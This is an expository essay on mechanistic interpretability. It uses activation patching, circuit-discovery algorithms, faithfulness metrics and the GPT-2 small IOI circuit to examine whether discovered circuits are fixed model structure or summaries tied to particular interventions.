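# Are circuits found by intervention fixed structure in a model, or summaries of how it responds to particular perturbations?

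## How circuits are found by intervening on a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Training produces millions or billions of numerical weights but no description of what they do. Researchers therefore look for circuits, which are small sets of a model's components or connections that carry out a given behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. They do this mainly by intervention, replacing an internal value while the model runs and recording how the output changes. They have published circuits for tasks such as copying repeated text, comparing dates and making verbs agree with their subjects. They disagree about whether such a circuit is a lasting part of the model or a summary of how the model responded to one particular set of inputs and replacements. Much of the disagreement depends on details of the procedure.

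### The model as a graph

The language models discussed here are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of this research, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At a given token, it puts weight on (or "attends to") certain earlier tokens and brings over a transformed version of the information there. An MLP block works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine the probability of each possible next token.

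Each head and each MLP block adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and every later component takes that total as its input. Because the total is a plain sum, a researcher can split it into the outputs that went into it. For example, the input to a head in layer 9 is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the heads and MLP blocks in earlier layers.

The model can therefore be drawn as a graph whose nodes are components, with an edge from each component to every later one that receives its output. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. There are so many because each attention head has three separate inputs: a query and a key, which together determine where it attends, and a value, which determines what it copies. A circuit is a subgraph that still connects the input to the logits.

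Researchers can choose what counts as a node in this graph. A node can be a whole head or an individual neuron, and the same head at two token positions can count as one node or two. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the options and finds advantages and drawbacks to each. Neurons, for instance, are easy to list and intervene on one by one, but the features that matter causally may not correspond to individual neurons.

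### One patching experiment

The most studied test case is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues analysed in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The model receives "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated one. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and it preferred the correct name 99.3 per cent of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent for the same task and model. The gap presumably comes from the scoring, since the higher figure is based on comparing only the two names, not every word the model might have produced.

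Activation patching takes three runs, illustrated here with invented numbers. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt above, the researcher stores every component's output, and the logit difference is 4. In the corrupted run, the second "John" becomes "Sally", so the prompt no longer indicates whether Mary or John is the likelier recipient, and the logit difference is 0. In the patched run, the researcher feeds in the clean prompt again but replaces one chosen head's output with the output stored from the corrupted run. The model then recomputes everything downstream of that head. If the logit difference is now 3, the patch has lowered it by 1, a quantity Mueller and colleagues call the indirect effect. For a metric m and an internal value z, the indirect effect is m(z = z₁) − m(do(z = z₂)), where z₁ is the value z takes naturally, z₂ is the replacement, and "do" marks an intervention.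 In practice, researchers average it over many pairs of prompts.

Noising, which puts a corrupted value into a clean run, tests necessity. If performance drops, the original value was necessary. Denoising tests sufficiency by running the model on the corrupted prompt and restoring one component to its clean value. If performance recovers, that component was sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give an example from sound classification. They ran a model on a recording of rain and inserted the output that its first feed-forward module (or MLP block) had produced on a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and the model changed its answer. Patching the second or third module also changed the answer, so more than one component can pass a test of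 sufficiency.

Noising and denoising can give different results. Suppose either of two heads can supply the right name without the other. Noising one changes nothing because the other still works, so a researcher who noises heads one at a time will miss both, but denoising will find them. If the behaviour needs both heads, noising will find both, but denoising only one may have no effect.

Patching a head's whole output also mixes its direct influence on the result with its influence through later heads. Wang and colleagues separated the two with a technique they called path patching. It sends the corrupted output only along the direct routes from the head to a chosen receiver, such as the logits or another head's query, and freezes the other heads at their clean values. Methods that test individual edges do much the same for one connection at a time.

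### What to put in place of an activation

Patching from a corrupted run is one of three common ways to remove, or ablate, a component's contribution. Zero ablation replaces the component's activation with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of prompts. Resample ablation, also called interchange ablation, replaces it with its value on a different input, as in the example with Sally.

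Wang and colleagues objected to replacing a head's output with zero because zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant offset, and deleting that offset disturbs them even if the head has no part in the task. Their results with zero ablation were noisy, so they used means. Replacing an output with its mean removes only the information that varies across the reference prompts, so the choice of prompts matters. Every ordinary IOI prompt contains a repeated name, and averaging over such prompts would have preserved the fact that a name repeats, which is the information the task requires. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, separately for each sentence template, to keep the grammar of each position intact.

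Mean ablation can also insert unrealistic values, because the average of several realistic activations may itself be unrealistic. If the activations lie on a circle, for example, their mean lies at the centre, a value the model never produces. Resample ablation avoids this by inserting only values that the component really produces. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) report this argument from earlier work, but say they prefer resample ablation because more interpretability projects had used it. The results of resample ablation depend on the pair of prompts. An edge that carries the same activation in both runs will show no effect, however much the model relies on it, so the experiment detects only how the model processes the differences between the two prompts. Hanna and colleagues expected mean and resample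 ablation to give similar results in practice, but in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that each choice can yield a different circuit.

### From single effects to a whole circuit

Conmy and colleagues describe a workflow that most earlier studies had followed without naming it. Researchers pick a behaviour, a set of prompts and a metric, and decide how finely to divide the model into nodes. They then patch repeatedly, working back from the output, until they have discarded as much of the graph as they can. They did the patching by hand at first, but three families of algorithm now automate it.

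Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), removes edges greedily, starting with the full graph and working from the output towards the input. At each node, it replaces the activation on each incoming edge in turn with its corrupted value and measures how much this increases the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the full model's output distribution and the remaining circuit's. The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical. If the increase is below a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit that matches the full model less closely. On the "Greater-Than" task, where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

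Greedy removal is sensitive to the order in which edges are tested. If two edges can substitute for each other, ACDC removes whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. Conmy and colleagues found that order affected the result in one of their experiments. The method is also slow, because each edge needs its own forward pass. Bayat Makou and colleagues used about 736 GPU-hours to extract 75 circuits from models of at most 1.4 billion parameters.

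Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, instead of testing each one in a separate experiment. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, run the model once on the clean prompt and once on the corrupted one, then compute the gradients in a single backward pass. An edge's score is (z′ − z) · ∇L, where z and z′ are its clean and corrupted activations and ∇L is the gradient of the loss at the receiving end. The score equals the change in loss that patching the edge would cause if the loss were linear. EAP then keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores. The loss is not linear, and on one task the estimates correlated only weakly with the true patching effects (R² = 0.27). EAP still matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of the paper's three tasks, so its ranking of edges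 can evidently be useful even when its estimates of their effects are poor.

The estimate can fail when the gradient is close to zero at the clean input, because the edge then scores near zero even if replacing its activation would change the output a great deal. EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients"), a variant by Hanna and colleagues, averages the gradient over several points on the line between the corrupted and the clean input (five in their experiments). On six tasks in GPT-2 small, its circuits reproduced the model's behaviour as well as EAP's or better, though circuits built from true patching effects sometimes beat both. Neither EAP nor EAP-IG guarantees that the chosen edges connect to one another, which Bayat Makou and colleagues give as a reason for preferring ACDC. On a copying task in models above 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered 2 to 15 per cent of the model's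 accuracy, compared with 79 to 99 per cent for ACDC circuits of the same size.

The third family learns the circuit by gradient descent. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) freeze the model's weights and give every edge a mask value between 0 and 1. At 1 the edge carries its clean activation, at 0 its corrupted one, and in between a blend of the two. Training adjusts all the values together to keep the output close to the full model's while pushing as many values as possible to zero. A cut-off such as 0.5 then determines which edges to keep. Learning the whole mask at once avoids ACDC's dependence on order, but the researcher must also choose a sparsity penalty and starting values. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) uses EAP scores to narrow the graph before training the mask, and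 *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies learned edge masks to acoustic models.

### Faithfulness and overlap

To check whether a candidate circuit does what the full model does, researchers keep the circuit's edges intact and ablate all the others at once. Hanna and colleagues do this by giving each node clean activations along the edges in the circuit and corrupted activations along the rest. If b is the full model's score on clean prompts, b′ its score on corrupted prompts and m the circuit's score, then faithfulness is (m − b′) / (b − b′). With the invented numbers from before, a circuit with a logit difference of 3.4 has a faithfulness of (3.4 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 0.85. Hanna and colleagues aimed for at least 0.85 with 1 to 2 per cent of the edges. Faithfulness can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out components working against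 the right answer can outperform the full model. It also depends on how much researchers leave intact, since the test is easier to pass if they keep every outgoing connection of a selected component instead of only the selected edges.

To compare two circuits, researchers often use the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number of edges that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges each, with 60 in common, have an index of 60/140, or 0.43, so the index can be below 0.5 even when circuits share most of their edges. The index expected by chance is far lower. Two random sets of 325 edges, 1 per cent of the edges in GPT-2 small, would share about three, for an index of 0.005.

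The index weights all edges equally, but losing one edge can break a circuit, while losing twenty others may make no difference. Hanna and colleagues found that circuits with high overlap could differ in faithfulness, and they warn against using one measure in place of the other.

### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, mostly with path patching and mean ablation. It has 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. In their notation, head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, with both numbered from zero.

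| Class | Heads | Role on the prompt about Mary and John |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about a token to the position after it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
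| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly copy names to the output once the name movers are gone |

Together the heads find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues checked several of these roles using methods other than ablation. For the name movers, they computed what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest logits more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

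Two of the classes were unexpected. The negative name movers lower the logit of the correct answer, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. Automated methods tend to miss them, and ACDC recovered them only at very small thresholds. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads had taken over. Such compensation makes it harder to infer a component's normal role from the effect of ablating it. The list of eight backup heads is partly a matter of convention, since it consists of the otherwise unclassified heads whose effect after the ablation exceeded a threshold of 2 per cent.

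When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every attention head outside the circuit, it kept 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. They left the MLP blocks running throughout, and the model could not do the task without them. They also set a stricter test, completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike when the same heads are removed from both. The two stayed similar when heads were removed at random, but a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal left their logit differences up to 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the full model's original logit difference of 3.56. A smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads was about as faithful as the full circuit, so faithfulness alone could not have decided between them.

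The account led to a correct prediction about new inputs. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, also repeating the other name should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name on 23.4 per cent of prompts, up from 0.7 per cent. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the model preferred the wrong name on 0.4 per cent. They conceded that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

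Researchers describe such results differently. Conmy and colleagues judge a method by whether it identifies the subgraph that corresponds to "the underlying algorithm implemented by the neural network", which assumes there is such an algorithm to find. Bayat Makou and colleagues define a circuit as any sparse subgraph that recovers the behaviour under a specified intervention and evaluation procedure, a definition they call "intentionally method-dependent". Both descriptions fit the 26 heads and the 87 per cent figure, so these results leave open what finding such a circuit shows about the model.

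## The two views stated exactly

On the fixed-structure view, a discovered circuit is a structure in the model that exists whatever experiment researchers use to find it. Two sound methods applied to the same behaviour in the same model should therefore yield the same circuit, even if one uses mean ablation and the other resample ablation, or if they use different prompts. Any disagreement should come from a fault in one of them, such as too few prompts or a poor gradient estimate. If sound methods still disagree after researchers have removed such faults, the view is false.

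On the local-summary view, a circuit summarizes how a model responds to one class of inputs and interventions, and is no guide to its responses outside that class. A circuit found with mean ablation on one set of prompts should then be no better than an arbitrary circuit of the same size at predicting the results of other ablations or other prompts. The view is false if circuits regularly do better.

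Both views can be false at once, since a circuit might hold for some new inputs and interventions but not others. Hardly anyone defends either view in its pure form, but authors' wording shows which one they lean toward.

### Who leans which way

In *Zoom In*, an essay on networks that process images, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that "Features are connected by weights, forming circuits" and that researchers can study these circuits rigorously. They called their claims deliberately speculative. They define a feature as a direction in a network's activation space. Because a circuit in this sense consists of features and weights, it is in the model before anyone ablates anything. They also proposed that analogous circuits form across models and tasks, which goes further than the fixed-structure view, since that view concerns a single model.

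Wang and colleagues say the field aims to "discover, understand, and verify the algorithms that model weights implement". They define a circuit as a subgraph "responsible for some behavior", and they designed their tests to ensure that circuit and model correspond in structure. Conmy and colleagues also wrote that a good method should find an underlying algorithm. But Wang and colleagues concluded from the backup heads that researchers find different structure in a model once they have ablated some of its components, which fits the view that circuits summarize how a model responds to particular perturbations.

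Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, lean towards the local-summary view. They call explanations "pragmatic computational summaries" and deny that a neural network has a single correct explanation. They still think some explanations are better than others. Once researchers have stated what an explanation must predict, what form it may take and how to score its errors, they argue, finding the best one becomes an "objective inference problem". Bayat Makou and colleagues' deliberately method-dependent definition of a circuit also fits the local-summary view.

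Two papers take positions between these views. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that evidence usually leaves a set of explanations that fit equally well, and that researchers can claim to have recovered only what those explanations share. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls all inference about mechanisms "measurement-dependent". It also refers to "different views of the same underlying system", which presupposes that such a system exists, and recommends looking for whatever stays the same across conditions.

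In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues coded 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. Papers commonly called a set of components "the circuit" after a patching experiment had shown only that the set affects the output. The coding relied on what verbs such as "encodes" usually mean, so the figure measures wording and is little evidence of how many findings were wrong.

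### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who calls a subgraph "the circuit" for a behaviour may be making any of four claims.

| Claim | What it means | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding in the weights | The trained weights make the components do what the account of the circuit attributes to them | The same method yields an equally good circuit in a network that never learned the task |
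| Uniqueness | No incompatible circuit accounts for the behaviour equally well | A second circuit that does |
| Invariance across inputs | The circuit still accounts for the behaviour on prompts unlike those used to find it | A collapse in faithfulness on new prompts |
| Invariance across interventions | The circuit still accounts for the behaviour when researchers replace activations with other values | A collapse in faithfulness under another kind of ablation |

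In a weak sense, every circuit is grounded in the weights. Asiaee (2026) points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that a network has no extra randomness, so a given input and intervention always produce the same activations and output. Any result a researcher records is therefore a fact about the weights. The stronger sense in the table needs evidence, because some methods also return plausible circuits from networks with random weights.

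Some of these claims can be true while others are false. If a model adds small numbers by one route and large numbers by another, each route could be grounded in the weights and be the only one for its range, but a circuit found on small numbers would fail on large ones. If either of two heads is enough to produce a behaviour, a circuit containing one of them might hold across all inputs without being unique. Evidence against one claim is therefore not necessarily evidence against the others. A paper that reports two different circuits for one behaviour may refute uniqueness without showing anything about whether the circuits are grounded in the weights.

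### The argument from relativity

The main argument for the local-summary view has three premises:

1. A component's measured effect depends on the input and on the value that replaces its activation.
2. Different choices of input and replacement value give different circuits.
3. What varies with the measurement is not a fixed property of the thing measured.

It follows that a circuit is not a fixed property of the model.

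Premise 1 is beyond dispute, since the formula for the indirect effect contains both the activation's natural value and its replacement.

Premise 2 is an empirical claim, and experiments with different ablations and prompts support it to varying degrees. But two circuits can also differ for other reasons, and Méloux and colleagues distinguish several. Estimates vary with the random sample of prompts and the search settings. If no explanation of the permitted form fits well, a method returns one poor fit or another. If several fit equally well, small choices decide which one it returns. The measured quantity may also not be the one the claim is about. A difference supports the argument only if it persists in larger samples. If two circuits fit equally well under both experiments, their difference is evidence against a unique circuit, but it does not show that the choice of intervention changed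 the answer.

Premise 3 is the weakest. Joshi and colleagues describe two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, but a magnet does. The result depends on the test, even though one filing was already magnetised before any test.

Differences between the results of interventions can reveal structure that no single intervention would. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, activity in a region in each half of the brain predicted the coming movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced the region on one side, its activity soon returned to its earlier pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. From this difference, the experimenters concluded that the two sides are partly redundant and that each can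 restore the other. Premise 3 would instead imply that the region has no fixed role in planning the movement.

A weaker version of premise 3 is true. If a result varies with the measurement, a full report of it has to mention the measurement. But this version supports only a weaker conclusion, that a claim about a circuit is incomplete until someone states the inputs and interventions it covers, and a defender of fixed structure can accept that.

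### A network small enough to check

Suppose a network's output is h₁ + h₂, where h₁ is always 1 and h₂ is 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest. The network answers "yes" if the sum is above 1.5 and "no" otherwise, so it answers "yes" exactly when h₂ is 1.

| Replacement value | Effect of replacing h₁ | Effect of replacing h₂ | Parts in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Every "yes" becomes "no" | Every "yes" becomes "no" | h₁ and h₂ |
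| Value on another input | None | The answer changes whenever the other input had a different h₂ | h₂ |
| Mean over all inputs | None | Every "yes" becomes "no" | h₂ |

The entry for replacing h₂ with its mean depends on the mix of inputs. With equal numbers of each kind, the mean is 0.5 and the sum is exactly 1.5, which is not above the threshold. If h₂ were 1 on 60 per cent of inputs, the sum would be 1.6 and every "no" would become "yes".

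Zero ablation and resample ablation give different results for h₁, so premises 1 and 2 both hold here. Measuring faithfulness does not resolve the difference, because faithfulness also depends on which ablation is used. If a researcher keeps h₂ and resamples h₁, the network's output is always correct. If the researcher keeps h₂ and sets h₁ to zero, the sum never exceeds 1, so the network always outputs "no", which is correct for half of the inputs.

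We can predict every entry in the table if we know that h₁ is always 1, that h₂ varies with the input and that the threshold is 1.5. Zero ablation shows that the network depends on the constant from h₁, and resampling shows that h₁ carries no information about the input. The weights determine both facts. The two circuits conflict only if someone reports them without saying what each intervention tests.

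In the example, one short description covers every kind of ablation. The complete weights of GPT-2 small also predict the result of every ablation, but the circuit was supposed to be a summary of those weights. The dispute is whether one circuit, much smaller than the model, can summarise the model's responses to many classes of intervention, or whether each class needs its own circuit, which would damage the fixed-structure view.

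A defender of fixed structure might object that zero ablation is unfair because h₁ is never 0 when the network runs normally. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) partly support this in *Causal Abstraction*, where they favour interchange interventions, the general form of resample ablation. They warn that an analysis without such interventions "will fail to uncover how the network reasons", even if it reveals how to control the network. But interchange interventions have no effect on h₁, because its value never changes. Restricting the experiments to realistic values removes the disagreement, but it also hides that the network's answer depends on h₁. Whether a constant belongs in the circuit depends on whether the researcher wants to know how the network tells inputs apart or what it needs to work.

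Joshi and colleagues recommend stating three things that reports of circuits often leave out. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if researchers could compute it exactly. The intervention class is the set of manipulations the claim covers. The equivalence class is the set of hypotheses that the evidence cannot tell apart. For h₁, the share of answers that change is a different estimand under each intervention. It is one half when researchers set h₁ to zero, and zero when they give h₁ its value from another input.

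They limit claims about patching in the same way. If replacing the activations at some layer makes a model refuse more requests, the experiment supports the claim that this replacement changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that the layer is the mechanism of refusal, since other components might have the same effect. Nor does it show that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). They place the claim that a component was necessary on one particular prompt on a higher rung of evidence, because it concerns what would have happened in that same case. Such a claim is easier to test in networks than in most systems, since a researcher can run the same prompt again with the component ablated. But the researcher must still choose what to hold fixed and what to put in place of the activation, which are the choices that made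 h₁ ambiguous.

### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues give a formal definition of what it is for a simple causal model, such as a three-step algorithm, to describe a network correctly. Call the network L and the simple model H. The definition uses two translations. One, written τ, turns a state of the network into a state of the simple model. The other, written ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the simple model. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

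τ(Solve(L under i)) = Solve(H under ω(i)),

where "Solve" stands for the values that all the variables take once the model has run. In words, altering the network, running it and translating the result must give the same state as making the corresponding alteration to the simple model and running that. H is a constructive abstraction of L if each variable in H also corresponds to its own separate group of variables in the network. The description omits any network variables that are left over.

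The interventions that ω covers are part of the definition, so the same simple model can be correct relative to one set of interventions and incorrect relative to another. For the network above, let H have an input, a variable B that is 1 or 0 depending on the input, and an answer that is "yes" when B is 1. B corresponds to h₂, and nothing in H corresponds to h₁. Setting h₂ to 0 or 1 in the network gives the same answer as setting B to 0 or 1 in H, so H is an abstraction of the network relative to those interventions. If a researcher extends ω to cover setting h₁ to zero, and maps this to no intervention on H, the equation fails on every input where h₂ is 1. The researcher then has to add a variable for h₁ to repair it.

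This framework also shows that a faithfulness test establishes little by itself. Geiger and colleagues represent such a test with a simple model that has only an input, an output and a switch. When the switch is off, the output is the network's normal output. When the researcher ablates every connection outside the circuit, the switch is on and the output is the behaviour under study. No variable in this model represents finding the names in a sentence or discarding the repeated one. The IOI circuit's faithfulness score therefore supports only the claim that its heads preserve most of the behaviour under one kind of mean ablation, and the account of what each head does rests on separate evidence.

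Real circuits never match exactly, so Geiger and colleagues also define a graded version. The researcher chooses a measure of distance between two states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic to summarise the distances. If the statistic is the average, a circuit can score well despite failing badly on rare interventions. An earlier version of the idea used the maximum, so that a single bad failure gives a poor score.

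### Explanations as surrogates

Méloux and colleagues start from the questions an explanation should answer. They treat an explanation as a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the network. A query is any well-defined question about the network, such as what it would output if a certain head were set to a certain value. The researcher declares a distribution μ over queries, a set E of permitted explanations, and a measure D of the error in an answer. The risk of an explanation e is its average error over the queries:

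L(e) = average over q drawn from μ of D(the network's answer to q, the answer e gives to q).

Ordinary faithfulness is a special case. E is the set of subgraphs, the queries concern the network's output when everything outside the subgraph is ablated, and D might be the KL divergence. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest risk. If several tie, Méloux and colleagues say the researcher should report all of them rather than pick one.

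They illustrate a tie with a network even smaller than the one above. The input X is 0 or 1, two internal parts, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Ablation sets a part to zero. If the only query is the network's output on a normal input, then A alone, B alone, and the two together all have zero risk. Preferring small circuits rules out the pair but leaves A and B tied. Since swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, no preference that treats them alike can separate them.

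Additional queries distinguish the circuits. When a researcher sets A to 1, the real network outputs 1 on every input. The circuit containing only B omits A, so it predicts that the output will still equal X, which is wrong whenever X is 0. The circuit containing only A fails in the same way when the researcher sets B to 1. Only the circuit with both parts predicts the output correctly for every query.

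In general, provided some permitted explanation answers every query exactly, adding queries can shrink the set of perfect explanations but not enlarge it. Researchers could therefore test the two views by gradually widening the class of interventions and checking which explanations still hold. If a small circuit still holds under a wide class, it has the kind of stability that the fixed-structure view predicts. If the circuit has to grow with each addition until it includes the whole model, the earlier circuits were local summaries. In the example with A and B, only the entire network still holds, and it offers no compression. Two-part networks cannot show whether large models behave the same way, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that finding interventions that separate redundant pathways in a large network is an open problem.

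### Scores as averages

Asiaee applies the idea to the scores that researchers report for circuits. A score is an average, θ = E[Y(X, I)], where X is an input and I is an intervention, each drawn from its own declared distribution, and Y is the result of one test on a scale from 0 to 1. In one of Asiaee's examples, each test swaps some coordinates of an internal state for their values on another input. The test is mild if each coordinate has a 0.1 probability of being swapped, and severe if the probability is 0.5. Asiaee treats the mild and severe averages as different claims about the network, not as two estimates of one underlying fidelity.

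For example, suppose we score the circuit containing only h₂ in the network h₁ + h₂ by the share of tests in which it gives the network's answer. The score is 1 if the tests resample h₁ and 0.5 if they set h₁ to zero. If nine tests in ten resample h₁ and the tenth sets it to zero, the score is 0.95. All three scores are correct, but a reader who saw only 0.95 would not learn that the circuit fails on half of the inputs when h₁ is set to zero.

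Running more of the same tests cannot extend the claim to a kind of ablation that they left out. By a standard bound that Asiaee uses, 738 independent tests are enough to estimate any such average to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the same average, for the same inputs and interventions. That would help a researcher judge whether two circuits differ by chance, which premise 2 of the argument from relativity requires.

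The central definition in each of these three formal accounts has a class of interventions as a parameter. Under any of them, calling something the circuit for a behaviour has no definite meaning until we specify that class. The local-summary view is right on this point, but the requirement doesn't limit how broad the class can be.

### Invariance as a matter of degree

In his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, the philosopher James Woodward argues that a relation between a cause and an effect can explain something if it is invariant under intervention, meaning that it continues to hold when someone changes the cause. It only has to hold over some range of changes. For example, a spring stretches in proportion to the load on it until the load becomes too great. The rule still explains how the spring behaves under ordinary loads, and understanding the rule includes knowing where it breaks down.

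The same reasoning applies to the claim that the toy network's answer depends only on h₂. Suppose a researcher replaces h₁ with some number a. The answer remains "yes" on inputs where h₂ is 1 as long as a is above 0.5, and it remains "no" on inputs where h₂ is 0 as long as a is at most 1.5. The claim therefore holds for every a above 0.5 and up to 1.5. Resampling and mean ablation set a to 1, in the middle of that range, while zero ablation sets it to 0, which is outside the range.

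On this view, a circuit can count as an explanation without holding under every intervention, and researchers can measure the range of interventions under which it does hold. A circuit that held only for the exact replacement values used to find it would have almost no range, and the local-summary view would describe it correctly. A circuit that held for most values its components take when the model runs normally, and for many values they never take, would nearly fit the fixed-structure view. The two extremes are precise, but there is no agreement on how wide the range must be for a circuit to count as structure rather than a summary.

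### Realists and pragmatists

The two views stem from an older disagreement in the philosophy of science. Realists hold that good theories describe what is really there, while pragmatists judge theories by what people can do with them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a realist account. They argue that a network that generalises to new data already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, in the form of computations over the representations it has learned. They call the ideal statement of this explanation the ur-explanation. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. Two programs that sort a list by different procedures would be behaviourally but not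 explanatorily faithful to each other.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's main argument adapts one from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who argued that the success of scientific theories' predictions would be a miracle if the theories were not at least roughly true. They apply it first to networks, whose success on new data would be equally surprising if their representations corresponded to nothing in the world. They then apply it to researchers' explanations. If an explanation predicts a model's activations at every layer, and those activations pass causal tests for being representations, the explanation is probably close to the ur-explanation.

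The no-miracles argument is strongest when no rival explanation would have succeeded as well. In the network with the redundant parts A and B, each part alone predicts the output perfectly but leaves out half of the mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement about intermediate activations would exclude both circuits, because each sets the other part to 0 even on inputs where that part is 1. Read strictly, though, the requirement would also exclude most published circuits, because researchers test them by replacing everything outside the circuit with values that the model does not have on that input. The no-miracles argument therefore supports a standard that the usual faithfulness test does not check.

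Even this realism allows explanations to be relative in several ways. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the ur-explanation for a stated distribution of inputs, so it need not stay the same across inputs. They also accept that the best explanation depends on what the interpreter already understands and how much precision the purpose requires. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly may need less detail than someone who wants to guarantee that it is safe.

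Pragmatists cannot ignore structure. Méloux and colleagues favour explanations that help people predict and control a model, but say their argument does not require rejecting realism. A realist who wants to recover the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out, so realists and pragmatists face the same question about identifiability. Joshi and colleagues raise a similar objection to a purely pragmatic approach. Success on a test task is useful only if it carries over to the cases people care about, and an explanation that fits the test for the wrong reasons may fail in those cases without warning.

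Joshi and colleagues hold a form of structuralism, the view that science discovers stable relations and not the ultimate nature of things. They compare different descriptions of a model to Cartesian and polar coordinates, which assign different numbers to the same point but describe the same geometry. Two circuits with different components could in principle be related this way if some translation between them preserved every prediction about interventions. If two circuits imply different results for the same intervention, the comparison does not apply. At least one of them describes the model incorrectly, and a researcher can find out which by carrying out the intervention.

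## Changing the intervention changes the circuit

The simplest way to test whether a circuit depends on the intervention is to keep the model and task fixed and change only the ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, did this with circuits published by other researchers. They listed six choices that go into a faithfulness test: how finely to divide the model; whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths; what value to insert; which token positions to ablate; whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one; and whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it. Among seven earlier studies, no two had made the same six choices.

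Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit kept 87 per cent of GPT-2 small's logit difference. They mean-ablated whole heads, sparing each circuit head at the token positions where the circuit used it. When Miller and colleagues ablated the edges outside the circuit instead of the heads, the score rose substantially. It fell when they inserted activations from another prompt instead of a mean, although for edges this drop was not statistically significant. It also fell when they ablated at every token position. Scores ranged from below 0 per cent, where the circuit gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one, to above 100 per cent, where the circuit's logit difference in favour of the right name exceeds the full model's. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, and the test that matched this description most closely gave a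 median well over 100 per cent. Averaging the ratio over prompts also gave a higher score than dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's.

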